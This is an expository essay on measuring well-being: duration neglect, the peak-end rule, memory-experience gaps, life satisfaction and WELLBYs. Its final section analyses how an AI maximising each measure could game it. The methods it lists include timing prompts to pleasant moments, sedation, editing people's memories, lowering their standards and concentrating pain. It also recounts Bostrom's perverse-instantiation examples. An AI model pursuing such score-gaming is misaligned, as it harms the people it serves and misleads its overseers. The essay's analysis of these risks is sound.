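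Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When does duration matter in judgment and decision making?*, challenged the claim that people generally neglect duration. *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000) then set out where the two of them agreed and disagreed with Kahneman. It reports Ariely and Loewenstein's argument that leaving duration out of a memory is usually sensible. Someone deciding whether to book a massage wants to know how pleasant massages are, and can choose the length separately. If memory stored only the total pleasure of the last massage, the person would have to divide that total by the last massage's length and multiply by the length of the next.

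On this view, duration neglect leads to bad decisions only when people don't know how long the next episode will last, can't control its length, and would have learned something about it from the length of the previous one, a combination that is rare. Kahneman replied that people normally evaluate events one at a time and then act on the stored evaluation, so duration doesn't affect many everyday choices. The cold-water experiment partly supports him, because the students knew they would repeat one of the two trials exactly and could have taken its length into account. But most people know how long a commute or a film will take before they choose it.

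As a practical remedy, the 1997 paper proposes asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, then multiplying the two answers. For the long cold-water trial, correct answers of 90 seconds and 7.8 would give a total of about 702, close to the actual 704. An assistant with a record of the duration would need to ask only about the average. The method would make the total reflect duration but would not remove errors in the remembered average.

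### When duration counts

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes from studies of the peak-end rule. They found an average correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later evaluations (confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), which accounts for about a third of the variation in evaluations. The peak-end score predicted evaluations better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the trend did, and duration had essentially no effect.

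The peak-end score did only about as well as the plain average of all the moments. The two are hard to tell apart because people who feel worse on average usually have worse peaks and endings too. In the colonoscopy trial, for example, average pain had a correlation of 0.56 with remembered discomfort, higher than either peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) alone. The plain average can also explain the cold-water result, since it falls from 8.5 to 7.8 in the long trial.

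A longer trial would distinguish the three measures. Suppose the student's hand stayed in the water for another hour with pain at 4.4. The summed pain would rise from about 704 to about 16,500, the plain average would fall to 4.5, and the peak-end average would stay at 6.45. Taken literally, the plain average implies that students would be keen to repeat this version, and the peak-end rule implies that they would like it no less than the 90-second one. Both predictions are hard to believe. Kahneman and colleagues expected duration to matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people had expected.

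The evidence for duration neglect is therefore stronger than the evidence that people use only the peak and the end. Duration neglect also matters more for a system that maximises remembered utility. It means that remembered utility behaves more like an average than a total, so the system would run the risks described earlier of maximising an average.

The 1997 paper acknowledges that the founding experiments cover a narrow range of experiences. The episodes were short and either entirely pleasant or entirely unpleasant, and the participants were passive. Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein agreed that duration matters in several situations. In labour pain or commuting, it may be the most important thing that people remember. Duration also matters when people know it before they choose, as when comparing a five-day cruise in first class with a two-week cruise in tourist class. And it affects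 ratings when the same people judge many episodes that vary systematically in length, because this draws their attention to time.

The wording of a question can also make duration seem irrelevant. Ariely and colleagues note that someone who asks "how painful was your colonoscopy?" normally wants to hear about the worst moment. A patient who leaves out how long it lasted is answering the question properly.

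Ariely and Loewenstein pointed out that only 17% of the patients in the original colonoscopy study had no drugs, and that some sedatives distort people's sense of time. Kahneman replied that the patients reported average peak pain of 7.7 out of 10, and that a prompt every minute would have helped them keep track of time. The later trial offers a partial test. Among the patients who had no anaesthetic, the correlation between duration and remembered discomfort was 0.01, but there were only about 75 of them, too few to rule out a correlation of 0.2.

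### Mixed experiences and older memories

Most experiences an assistant might plan, such as a holiday or a dinner with relatives, have both pleasant and unpleasant moments. It isn't obvious how to apply the peak-end rule to them, because the best and worst moments are both peaks.

The errors can also be larger. Ten minutes of intense pleasure at +8 followed by five hours of mild discomfort at −1 gives a total of 80 − 300 = −220, summed over each minute. If the pleasure counts as the peak, the peak-end average is (8 − 1) / 2 = +3.5, so the person remembers the evening as good even though its total was negative. Kahneman and colleagues suspected that such duration neglect helps explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction.

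Duration matters more in experiments that mix pleasant and unpleasant material. In a conference poster, Li and Lapate report that they showed 60 students sequences of four to seven very short clips, some pleasant and some unpleasant, and asked how each sequence had made them feel overall. Peaks and endings had extra influence, mainly because of the unpleasant clips, but the students also took duration into account. Endings mattered more in longer sequences, which may mean that people can combine only a limited number of feelings. Students who remembered the unpleasant clips as longer than they were also gave less accurate overall ratings, and this error was more common among those prone to negative feelings. The study shows that people can take duration into account over short periods, but each sequence lasted about half a minute at most, so it does not show whether they do so when they look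 back on a holiday.

The peak-end rule seems to weaken as memories age. *From Experience to Memory* describes a study of holidays in which peaks and endings predicted how people evaluated the trip one day and three weeks after it ended, but not after seven weeks. One explanation is that people forget the details and rely on general beliefs, such as that beach holidays are relaxing. If an assistant asks about a holiday the next morning and again two months later, the two ratings might therefore be based on different information, even if they are the same.

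The rule also does not work especially well for ordinary days. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research that used day reconstruction in three national samples. The average feeling, weighted by duration, best predicted how people evaluated a whole day, and they largely ignored how the day ended. Days may be a special case because everyone knows roughly how long they are. They are also about equally long, so neglecting their duration would do no harm.

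### Looking back on four weeks

Finding out what people remember of everyday life requires a record of how they felt at the time. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch et al., 2025) combined four experience sampling studies, with 1,889 participants and 131,575 reports in total. Participants answered four or five prompts a day for four weeks, rating their happiness from 1 to 6. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement "In general, I feel happy". In three of the studies, the researchers also randomly assigned each person to report either how happy they had felt over the past four weeks or what their average response to the happiness prompts had been.

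Scharbert and colleagues then calculated how well a person's average report, single happiest report and last report predicted each answer. The weights in the table show how many standard deviations the answer changes when one of these rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay the same.

| Question | Average report | Happiest report | Last report | Variation explained by average alone | Variation explained by all three |
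|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy in general | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| Happy over the past four weeks | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| Average response to the prompts | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 55.1% |

The average was by far the best predictor for every question. Adding the happiest and last reports explained at most another 2.4 percentage points of the variation. When people estimated their average response, neither the happiest nor the last report had a statistically significant effect.

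These results look very different from those of the cold-water experiment, partly because the experiences differ so much in length. The last 30 seconds are a third of a 90-second trial, but a single report is only one of about seventy over four weeks. The rating scale may also hide some of the effect of peaks. People's happiest reports averaged 5.49 out of 6, so most peaks were close to the top of the scale and varied too little between people to explain much of the difference in their memories.

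Longer peaks had more influence. A person's happiest week had a weight of 0.21 even when the question was about their average response. Scharbert and colleagues warn that this may be partly a statistical artefact, because a week supplies about a quarter of the reports in the overall average. But people may also have good reason to treat a wonderful week as better evidence about their month than a single wonderful moment.

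The same reasoning applies to endings. If someone's life improved during the month, their most recent reports are relevant to how happy they are "in general", so giving those reports extra weight is not clearly an error. It would be an error only if the person were trying to report the average.

Rewording the question is therefore an easy way to bring recall closer to the average of momentary reports. The researchers assigned the two more specific questions at random, so the difference between 34.2% and 54.9% of variation explained is probably due to the wording. But the better question works only for people who have already answered prompts for weeks, and a retrospective question is less necessary for them. Scharbert and colleagues suggest that referring to concrete situations could help more generally, as day reconstruction already does for a single day. Another limitation is that most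 participants were young women in Germany and Poland. The pattern also differed for other feelings. For anxiety, for example, peaks mattered more than endings.

### The memory-experience gap

Even if people's answers rank their months correctly, the answers can all be too high or too low. The *memory-experience gap* is the difference between a person's rating of a whole period and the average of the ratings they made during it. In the four-week studies, people recalled being both happier and more anxious than they had reported at the time, and they exaggerated their anxiety more. When the question was about the past four weeks, recalled happiness was too high by 0.33 standard deviations and recalled anxiety by 1.20. When it was about their average response, the figures were 0.35 and 0.67.

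These gaps partly cancel in a hedonic balance, but the larger one determines which way the balance shifts. Suppose one standard deviation equals one point for both feelings, and someone's reports at the time averaged 4.0 for happiness and 3.4 for anxiety.

| Source of the ratings | Happiness | Anxiety | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports at the time | 4.00 | 3.40 | +0.60 |
| Recall of the past four weeks | 4.33 | 4.60 | −0.27 |
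| Recall of the average response | 4.35 | 4.07 | +0.28 |

When the person is asked about the past four weeks, their positive balance becomes negative, although they recall being happier than they were. When they are asked about their average response, the balance stays positive but shrinks by about half. Anxiety is only one unpleasant feeling, so a balance based on several might shift by a different amount. Stress showed a similar pattern, with gaps of 1.13 and 0.46.

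A gap that was the same for everyone would matter only if a developer changed how well-being was measured. Suppose an assistant repeatedly asked someone how they felt for a month, then switched to a monthly questionnaire to avoid interrupting them. On these figures, their recorded balance would fall by 0.87 points even if their life had not changed, and the assistant might try to fix a problem that did not exist.

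However, the gap varies between people. Urban, Charles and colleagues (2018), in *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions*, studied 1,657 American adults who reported their emotions on eight consecutive days and, on the last day, recalled their emotions over the week. Participants overestimated only their negative emotions, anger most of all. The overestimate was largest among the 158 people who had met the criteria for depression in a survey about six months earlier. These people also reported more negative emotion in their daily reports, so the difference between them and the other participants was real, but recall exaggerated it. A system that used weekly recall to decide whom to help would choose broadly the right group but overestimate how much worse their weeks had been.

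It is unclear why recalled happiness was too high in the four-week studies but recalled positive emotion was not in this one. Scharbert and colleagues cite earlier research in which older people overestimated positive feelings more than younger people did. That would predict more overestimation among the American participants, who were 57 on average, than among the others, most of whom were much younger. The studies also differed in that the Americans rated how much of the time they had felt each emotion, and did so once a day instead of several times.

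Many researchers have treated the gap as evidence that memory exaggerates past feelings. Anvari, Moeck and colleagues (2024) argue in *The “Memory-Experience Gap” for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias* that the usual comparison can't show this. A rating of last week relies on memory, but it also covers a longer period than a rating of today, and people may summarise long periods differently from short ones.

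In a study designed to separate the two explanations, 399 people rated their feelings over several timeframes during one week, then rated the same timeframes again from memory. As in earlier studies, their ratings for the whole week were higher than the average of their daily ratings, for both positive and negative feelings. But when they rated each day from memory at the end of the week, the ratings were lower than those they had given at the time. If memory exaggerated feelings in general, these ratings should have been higher.

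An invented example shows how both results can occur together. Someone is very anxious on Monday and calm for the rest of the week, and rates the days 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which average 1.57. On Sunday they remember Monday as a 4, so the remembered days average 1.43. Asked how anxious they felt "this week", they answer 3, because they don't consider a week with one very anxious day calm. They remember slightly less anxiety than they reported each day, so the whole gap between 1.57 and 3 comes from how they summarise seven days in one number.

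For anxiety, the randomised wording in the four-week studies supports this explanation. Both groups had the same length of time to remember, but asking for an average response instead of a rating of the period cut the gap from 1.20 to 0.67. The change in wording did not reduce the gap for happiness, so different ways of summarising may not be the full explanation. Anvari and colleagues used an online convenience sample and compared weeks with days, not with moments. A day's rating is itself a summary, and it could differ from the average of that day's moments for the same reason that a week's rating differs from the average of its daily ratings.

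How to correct the gap depends on its cause. If memory exaggerated feelings, an assistant could help by showing people their calendar or photographs before asking about the week. If the gap comes from summarising, these reminders would do little, because someone who remembers every day correctly can still rate the week by its worst day.

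## How people judge their lives as a whole

When people rate how anxious they were last week, they are summarising their feelings, though perhaps badly. Rating their *life satisfaction* requires them to decide what a satisfying life would contain and how close their own life comes to it. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, describe how people compare their circumstances with those of others and with their own past, and ask whether their life has a purpose. Even someone who remembered every feeling of the past year perfectly would have to do all of this before answering.

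Researchers mostly use one of two questions. One, which the OECD recommends, is about how satisfied people are with "life as a whole these days". In the other, the Cantril ladder, people rate their lives from 0, for the worst life they think they could have, to 10, for the best. The ladder makes the standard of comparison explicit, but each person has to imagine what the best and worst lives would be.

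A university degree is a simple case in which people's judgement of their lives differs from their daily feelings. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily telephone survey of Americans. Graduates placed themselves about 0.3 points higher on the ladder than otherwise similar people without a degree. They were hardly any happier, less worried or less sad the day before, and they reported more stress. People count a degree as an achievement when they judge their lives, even if it does not make their days more pleasant.

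The two measures are still related. Kahneman told Gallup, the polling company that ran the survey, that nobody claims they are independent, only that different things improve them. In the German data of Knabe and colleagues, life satisfaction correlated with the previous day's net affect at 0.32. That figure probably understates the connection, because one day is a poor sample of how a person usually feels.

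### The well-being-adjusted life year

Analysts who want to compare policies can turn life satisfaction into a quantity. A *well-being-adjusted life year*, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. The benefit of a policy is then

WELLBYs = change in life satisfaction × people × years

Suppose a counselling service raises the life satisfaction of 200 people by 0.5 points for three years, producing 300 WELLBYs. A housing scheme that raises the life satisfaction of 40 people by 2 points for four years produces 320. If the counselling costs £600,000 and the housing £960,000, the counselling costs £2,000 per WELLBY and the housing £3,000, so a government with a limited budget would fund the counselling first.

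Adding up people's ratings of their lives works like calculating total utility, but with judgements instead of feelings. This method counts a rise from 3 to 4 as worth the same as a rise from 7 to 8, and a point as worth the same for everyone.

### Income

Kahneman and Deaton found that ladder scores kept rising with income. People with household incomes above $120,000 scored 0.23 points higher than those between $90,000 and $120,000, who scored 0.23 points higher than the group below them. Reports of the previous day's feelings improved with income only up to about $75,000. They concluded that high income buys life satisfaction but not happiness.

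Killingsworth's smartphone study, described earlier, found no such plateau. He and Kahneman then worked on the disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalyzed the smartphone data, looking separately at happier and unhappier people within each income band, and found both a plateau and a continued rise. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income was 1.90 up to $100,000 and 0.34 above it, too small to distinguish from zero. Around the middle of the distribution, happiness rose steadily across the whole income range, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000.

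They suggest that the unhappiness that remains at high incomes comes from things like bereavement and depression, which money does little to relieve. They also trace the 2010 result to the yes-or-no questions discussed earlier. Those questions could identify unhappy people but not separate the fairly happy from the very happy, so they detected a real plateau in unhappiness.

This does not show what a pay rise would do for an unhappy person, because the people at the 15th percentile of happiness among those earning $60,000 are not the same people as those at that percentile among those earning $200,000. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object that a causal reading also requires assuming that the data identify the effect of income at each level of happiness, and that people keep roughly the same rank in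 happiness when their incomes change. The 2023 paper describes its results as cross-sectional associations, although some of its wording suggests causation.

After the reanalysis, the contrast between satisfaction and feelings is smaller than the 2010 title implies. In Killingsworth's data, log income correlated only weakly with life satisfaction (0.17) and momentary feelings (0.09). Median happiness at $250,000 was only about five points out of 100 higher than at $15,000.

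The choice of measure matters more when income has to be compared with something else. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a headache was associated with a loss of positive feeling more than four times as large as the gain associated with having roughly four times the income. On the ladder, the headache was associated with a smaller difference than the income was. Part of this may be an artefact, since the survey asked about headaches and feelings on the same day. But a planner choosing between pain relief and higher incomes could easily reach opposite decisions depending on the measure.

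### Unemployment

Unemployment produces the widest gap between the two measures. Knabe and colleagues interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg and measured their feelings by day reconstruction. In *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being*, Hoang and Knabe (2020) used a representative British survey in which 3,389 employed and 123 unemployed adults rated how much they enjoyed each activity, most of them on one weekday and one weekend day.

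| Measure | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Germany: net affect over the day (−10 to 10) | 4.23 | 4.24 |
| Britain: life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.63 | 6.23 |
| Britain: enjoyment over the day (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.47 |

Knabe and colleagues split the German result into two parts. If employed people kept their schedules but felt as the unemployed do during the same non-work activities, their net affect would fall by 0.45. Spending their time as the unemployed do would then raise it by 0.46, which cancels the loss. On Sundays, when hardly anyone was at work, the employed reported a better day than the unemployed, which supports this explanation.

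The German sample has weaknesses. Interviewers approached unemployed people in employment offices, and only about 15% agreed to take part. More than half of the employed group had a degree, compared with 14% of the unemployed group. The British survey is more representative, and it provides little evidence that unemployed people enjoy the same activities less than employed people do. The gap in enjoyment nearly disappears after adjustment for income, age, education and family circumstances, but a gap of 0.94 points in satisfaction remains.

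American results are less consistent. Hoang and Knabe cite one study that found people who had recently lost their jobs were sadder over the whole day, and others that found no difference in daily feelings. FORRT's *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being, and Unemployment*, from an atlas of replications, classes a later attempt on American data as mixed because the result depended on how the researchers defined unemployment and which measure of feeling they used. The safest conclusion is that unemployment lowers life satisfaction far more than it worsens daily feelings, and it may not worsen them at all.

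Hoang and Knabe explain the difference in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Losing a job moves people further from the life they think they should have. A question about life as a whole reminds them of this, while watching television or eating lunch mostly does not. In the British survey, unemployed people also rated the things they do as less worthwhile, at 6.80 out of 10 compared with 7.77.

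Suppose a programme finds jobs for 50 people, who keep them for two years. In Britain, the gap in life satisfaction between employed and unemployed people is 1.19 points after adjusting for personal characteristics but not for income, which a job is supposed to raise. If unemployment causes the whole gap, the programme is worth 1.19 × 50 × 2 = 119 WELLBYs. With the same adjustment, employed people's daily enjoyment is 0.16 points *lower* on the seven-point scale, so an analyst who counted only enjoyment would conclude that the programme did slight harm.

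### Children

Parenthood is a popular example of something that makes life feel worse but seem better, though the evidence for that is weaker than it is for unemployment. Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone used survey data from 1.8 million Americans, who rated their lives on the ladder and reported whether they had felt various emotions "a lot" the day before. According to Live Science, people with children at home rated their lives higher overall, but they differed from other people in ways that affect the ratings. Princeton University's *Americans with and without children at home report similar life satisfaction* (2014) gives the main result in its title.

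Parents and non-parents may rate their lives similarly because people who want children tend to have them and people who don't want them tend not to, so neither group has much reason to be less satisfied. Deaton and Stone said that their argument does not apply in countries where there is strong social pressure to become a parent, and Deaton noted that parents there do rate their lives lower on average.

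People with children at home differ from others somewhat more in their feelings than in how they rate their lives. In the earlier data from Kahneman and Deaton, they were roughly seven percentage points more likely to report a lot of stress and slightly more likely to report worry and sadness, but hardly differed in positive feelings. They placed themselves only about 0.07 points lower on the ladder.

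Having children is also different from spending time with them. Employed Germans rated their satisfaction while looking after children at 7.14 out of 10, just below their average of 7.23 for the whole day. Employed people in Britain rated their enjoyment of childcare at 5.76 out of 7, above their average of 5.29 across activities. Both groups rated childcare above work.

*Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?*, an analysis of 5,556 people in ten countries, found almost no difference between parents and non-parents in either feelings or life satisfaction. Parents did report slightly more meaning in life, especially mothers. If these findings are right, parenthood is a better example of how both measures could miss meaning in life than of how feelings and life satisfaction can differ.

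### What Kahneman came to think people want

Kahneman argued for years that feelings should be measured as they happen. He based his 1999 account of objective happiness on these feelings and used day reconstruction to collect reports of them cheaply. According to Frijters, the gap between experience and memory led Kahneman to ask whether a doctor should care about the patient who is in pain now or the one who will remember it. At first, Kahneman chose the patient in pain.

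By 2018 he had changed his mind about what people want. "People don't want to be happy the way I've defined the term," he told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, in an interview that Frijters quotes. He thought they cared much more about being satisfied with the story they tell about their lives. He added that he had developed tools for understanding something most people were not interested in, though he still considered it important. He also thought there was wide agreement that society should reduce suffering, but much less agreement that it should make people happier.

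Frijters takes this as an embrace of life satisfaction, but the quoted words are only about what people *want*. A hedonist can accept that people want satisfying lives and still hold that only their feelings make those lives good for them. Inferring what is good for people from what they want requires a theory on which getting what you want is what makes your life go well.

The most direct test of the claim about wants would be to have people choose between a life that feels better and a life they would rate more highly. Real decisions give a rougher indication. The unemployed people in the German study spent an average of 34 minutes a day looking for work, which was the activity they liked least. The jobs they wanted would fill much of their day with working, which employed people rank near the bottom. This looks like choosing a life they would rate more highly over one that feels better,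 but they may simply have wanted the money, since their households lived on €888 a month, compared with €2,974 for the employed. They may also have wrongly expected a job to make their days more pleasant.

Even a clean choice between two described lives would be hard to interpret. To choose, people have to evaluate each life as a whole, just as they do when answering a life satisfaction question. They don't draw on how each life feels from moment to moment. The procedure itself may therefore favour life satisfaction over momentary feelings.

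### Why governments use life satisfaction

Frijters wrote in 2024 that he knew of no official evaluation of a well-being policy that uses a clear measure of momentary happiness. The Human Development Index and the United Nations' Agenda 2030 don't include one either. One reason, judging by his account of Kahneman's change of view, may be that life satisfaction, unlike happiness measured by day reconstruction, falls when people lose their jobs, which fits with their efforts to find new ones. Time must matter too, since a life satisfaction question takes a few seconds to answer, while the German diary interviews took 30 to 60 minutes.

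Agreement with people's choices is only limited evidence for a measure, though, because the measure may contain the same errors as the choices. The evaluations of the students who chose the longer cold-water trial also predicted their decision, which Kahneman considered a mistake.

Frijters raises problems with the change. A pain happens at a definite time, but the story people tell about their lives keeps changing, and media and influencers can alter it. He asks whether policymakers should count the version people tell at election time or some average. He also points out that if only the story matters, misleading people to improve it becomes an acceptable policy tool.

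### Objections to the ratings

A common complaint is that people answer according to their mood when interviewed. Weekends provide a check, because they improve many people's moods at once. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, stress was roughly 14 percentage points less common on weekend days, but people interviewed at a weekend placed themselves less than 0.01 points higher on the ladder. Ordinary good moods evidently have little effect on the judgement. Worse states might have a larger effect. People who had had a headache the day before placed themselves half a point lower, even after adjustment for diagnosed illnesses, though frequent headaches could also be a sound reason to rate one's life lower.

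The effect of context is harder to dismiss. Some of the unemployed Germans answered in the employment office, where it would have been hard not to think about being out of work. This could have widened the German gap of 2.5 points, which is much larger than the British one, although the group's long unemployment and reliance on means-tested benefits could also have contributed. Researchers usually try to control what people have just been thinking about. Killingsworth, for example, placed two of his measures of life satisfaction before any question about income. A fixed question order keeps the error constant, but it does not help if the setting reminds only one group of its troubles.

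Critics also say that people get used to almost anything, so satisfaction gradually returns to its old level and hides lasting changes. Kahneman and Deaton accept that the pleasure of a pay rise is likely to fade. But this may be a real change in well-being rather than a measurement error. If a raise stops making any difference to someone, a good measure should show it. People also do not adapt to everything. Hoang and Knabe report that life satisfaction falls after a job loss, stays low while the person is out of work, and does not fully recover when they find a new job. They cite German research in which becoming unemployed affected emotions only in the short run, so in this case people's feelings adapt even though their judgement of their lives does not.

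A deeper problem is that people's ratings can change when their standards do. Knabe and colleagues think that unemployed people stay dissatisfied because they keep their old aspirations. If they gave those up, their ratings would rise without anyone finding a job. This matters a great deal for a system that can influence what people aspire to. Unemployed people's ratings may also partly reflect how far they fall short of other people's expectations, not just their own.

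A defender of life satisfaction can reply that people are entitled to judge their lives by standards they learned from others, since all standards are learned that way. This is a good answer when the aim is to respect one person's view of their own life at one time, but it is much less convincing when the aim is to compare two people, or the same person before and after their standards changed.

Finally, there are doubts about adding the ratings up, because the steps on the scale may be unequal and people may use the scale differently. The evidence discussed earlier suggests that this is a moderate problem for large groups and a serious one for individuals. The WELLBY can also count the same good year more than once. Suppose someone who normally answers 7 has a wonderful year and answers 9, then answers 7.5 for the next four years because that year still makes their life as a whole look better.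 The wonderful year adds 2 WELLBYs at the time and another 2 over the next four years. Both amounts belong in the total if the memory really improves the later years, but the second is double counting if the person is only including the same good year in each new judgement. The words "these days" in the standard question should limit this by directing people to the present, although "life as a whole" encourages them to look further back.

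## What happens when an AI maximises each measure

*Goodhart's law* began as a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with rewording the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising its general form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, because many measures keep working as targets for a while. How long they last depends on how hard someone optimises for them.

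Because the score (M) is the sum of well-being (W) and error (E), a system that picks the action with the highest score favours error as well as well-being. Bidders at auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI systems that generate many answers and keep the one with the best score.

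Suppose that for most actions, W and E each vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. But one action in a thousand exploits a flaw in the measure, so it always scores 20 even though it lowers the person's well-being by 10.

| Actions compared | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Average score of the chosen action | Average effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
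| 10 | 1% | 2.4 | +1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 5.1 | +0.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 14.3 | −5.5 |

The score keeps rising, while well-being first improves and then collapses. A developer who tested the system with ten options at a time would probably conclude that the measure worked.

### Three outings

The measures can also rank options differently when there is no flaw to exploit. Suppose an assistant has to choose one of three four-hour outings for someone and can predict exactly how each hour will feel.

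| Outing | Feeling in each hour | Total utility | Peak-end average | U-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +3, +3, +3 | 12 | 3 | 0% |
| B | +8, −2, −2, +6 | 10 | 7 | 50% |
| C | +5, +5, +5, −1 | 14 | 2 | 25% |

An AI maximising total utility would choose C, which has three very good hours and a slightly unpleasant trip home. One maximising the peak-end average would choose B, which has a thrilling start, a good finish and two bad hours that hardly affect the memory. The peak-end rule is only a rough guide to mixed experiences, though, so a real person might not remember B so fondly. An AI using the U-index would choose A because it is the only outing without an unpleasant hour. Life satisfaction would be little help, since one afternoon rarely changes how people rate their lives.

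These mistakes are small. By total utility, choosing B instead of C loses 4 points, and choosing A loses 2. C also may not be the best option. If each unpleasant hour counts w times its rating, C is worth 15 − w and A is worth 12, so A is better when w exceeds 3.

The loss of well-being grows when the assistant can design outings as well as choose them. If it lowers B's two middle hours from −2 to −7, total utility falls from 10 to 0 but the peak-end average is still 7. If it sets every hour of A to +0.5, total utility falls from 12 to 2 but the U-index stays at a perfect 0%. An assistant that made either change to save money or effort would score just as well on its own measure. Total utility reflects these losses as long as the hourly readings are right, but the easiest way to raise it is then to change the readings.

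### The cheapest way to raise each measure

Something happens to a person, they feel it, they may later remember or judge it, and then they give the answer that becomes their well-being score. If an AI system changes only the answer, the report is distorted and the person is no better off on any theory of well-being. Better survey methods help against this, but not when the system changes the feeling, memory or judgement itself, because the person can then report it honestly.

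| Measure | Ways to distort the report | Ways to change what people report on |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary ratings | Timing prompts to follow treats | Sedation, brain stimulation, avoiding worthwhile effort |
| Remembered utility | Asking when the person is in a good mood | Staged endings, altered memories |
| Life satisfaction | Changing what people take a 10 to mean | Lowering people's standards |
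| U-index | Adding pleasant feelings to the questionnaire | Sedation, packing pain into fewer hours |

The easiest way to inflate momentary ratings is to make them coincide with pleasant moments. Suppose an assistant sends five prompts a day and arranges a pleasant ten minutes around each one. The person feels +6 for those 50 minutes and −1 for the rest of a sixteen-hour waking day. The recorded average is +6, but the true average is about −0.6. Prompting at random times prevents this, as long as the assistant neither sets the schedule nor learns it in advance.

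Prompting people at random times does not prevent an assistant from changing the feelings being measured. Sedation would raise the average of anyone who usually feels worse than neutral, and direct brain stimulation could raise it for everyone else. A system with no access to drugs or electrodes could still steer people away from effort. It would tell the unemployed Germans in the study described earlier to stop looking for work, the activity they liked least. Sometimes a longer record would correct this, because it would include the better feelings that effort leads to later. But if the effort leads only to achievement or meaning, the measure will miss the benefit however long the record is.

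A system that maximises remembered utility would concentrate on endings. Most students in the cold-water experiment chose to repeat the longer, more painful trial because it ended more gently, and a hospital's scheduling system could exploit the same effect with every patient. Suppose the hospital could spend the same money on either shortening a steadily painful treatment from three hours to twenty minutes or making its last five minutes comfortable. If patients neglect duration when they remember the treatment, the system would choose the comfortable ending and keep the treatment three hours long.

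It could also change memories directly, even without drugs. An assistant that keeps someone's photographs and talks through the day with them each evening could leave out the bad hours. Fonder memories have some value because people enjoy looking back on good times. But they don't improve the hours that have already happened, and the person loses information that might have kept them from repeating a bad experience.

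Life satisfaction scores are vulnerable to manipulation because people decide for themselves what each number means. Suppose a message costing £1 per person persuades people that a 10 means "about as good as life gets for someone like you", and this raises their answers by 0.2 points for a year. That works out at £5 per WELLBY, compared with £2,000 for the counselling service in the earlier example, even though nobody's opinion of their life has changed. Lowering people's standards for their lives is different, because they can then sincerely rate their lives higher.

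It is hard to separate acceptable changes to people's standards from harmful ones, because helping people drop a standard can be good for them. A therapist might help a patient stop measuring herself against a brother she never wanted to resemble. One reasonable test is whether the person would still accept the new standard after learning how the system brought about the change and what the system stood to gain. A system that pursues only the rating has no reason to apply this test.

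The U-index leads an AI to neglect intense pain. Once an hour counts as unpleasant, making it worse doesn't change the index, so the system can improve its score by concentrating pain into as few hours as possible. Replacing four hours at −1 with three hours at +1 and one at −10 cuts unpleasant time by three quarters, but lowers the total from −4 to −7. Sedation works here too, since someone who feels nothing has a perfect score. A developer could also improve the score by adding pleasant feelings to the questionnaire.

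### Perverse instantiation

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote a human value, such as happiness, and has to express that value as a utility function. He uses the term *perverse instantiation* for cases where the AI satisfies the stated goal in a way that its programmers did not foresee and would hate.

An essay published by IEET, a think tank that studies emerging technology, goes through Nick Bostrom's examples. An AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles in a permanent grin. The programmers then forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When the programmers ask it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

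Paralysing people's faces into a smile produces outward evidence of happiness without the happiness, much as a badly timed prompt produces a high rating. A hedonist can therefore reject that result as fake. But the electrodes may produce real pleasure, so a hedonist has trouble rejecting them unless the stimulation causes suffering later or prevents greater pleasure.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, use such cases as evidence about what people value. They cite research suggesting that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A sufficiently powerful system could add as much gloss as possible to one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying still on the ground. They think our dislike of this outcome suggests that we value more than pleasure. A hedonist can reply that we dislike it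 because we imagine the scene from outside, where it looks dull, and that the person on the ground isn't bored.

The same problem arises if a system is told to satisfy people's desires instead of maximising pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that changing the desires would be easier than fulfilling them. One reason is that each person's preferences are partly inconsistent, so no possible world satisfies all of them. Another is that different people's preferences conflict, and the conflict would disappear if everyone wanted only to lie on the ground. Similarly, a system could raise life satisfaction by lowering people's standards.

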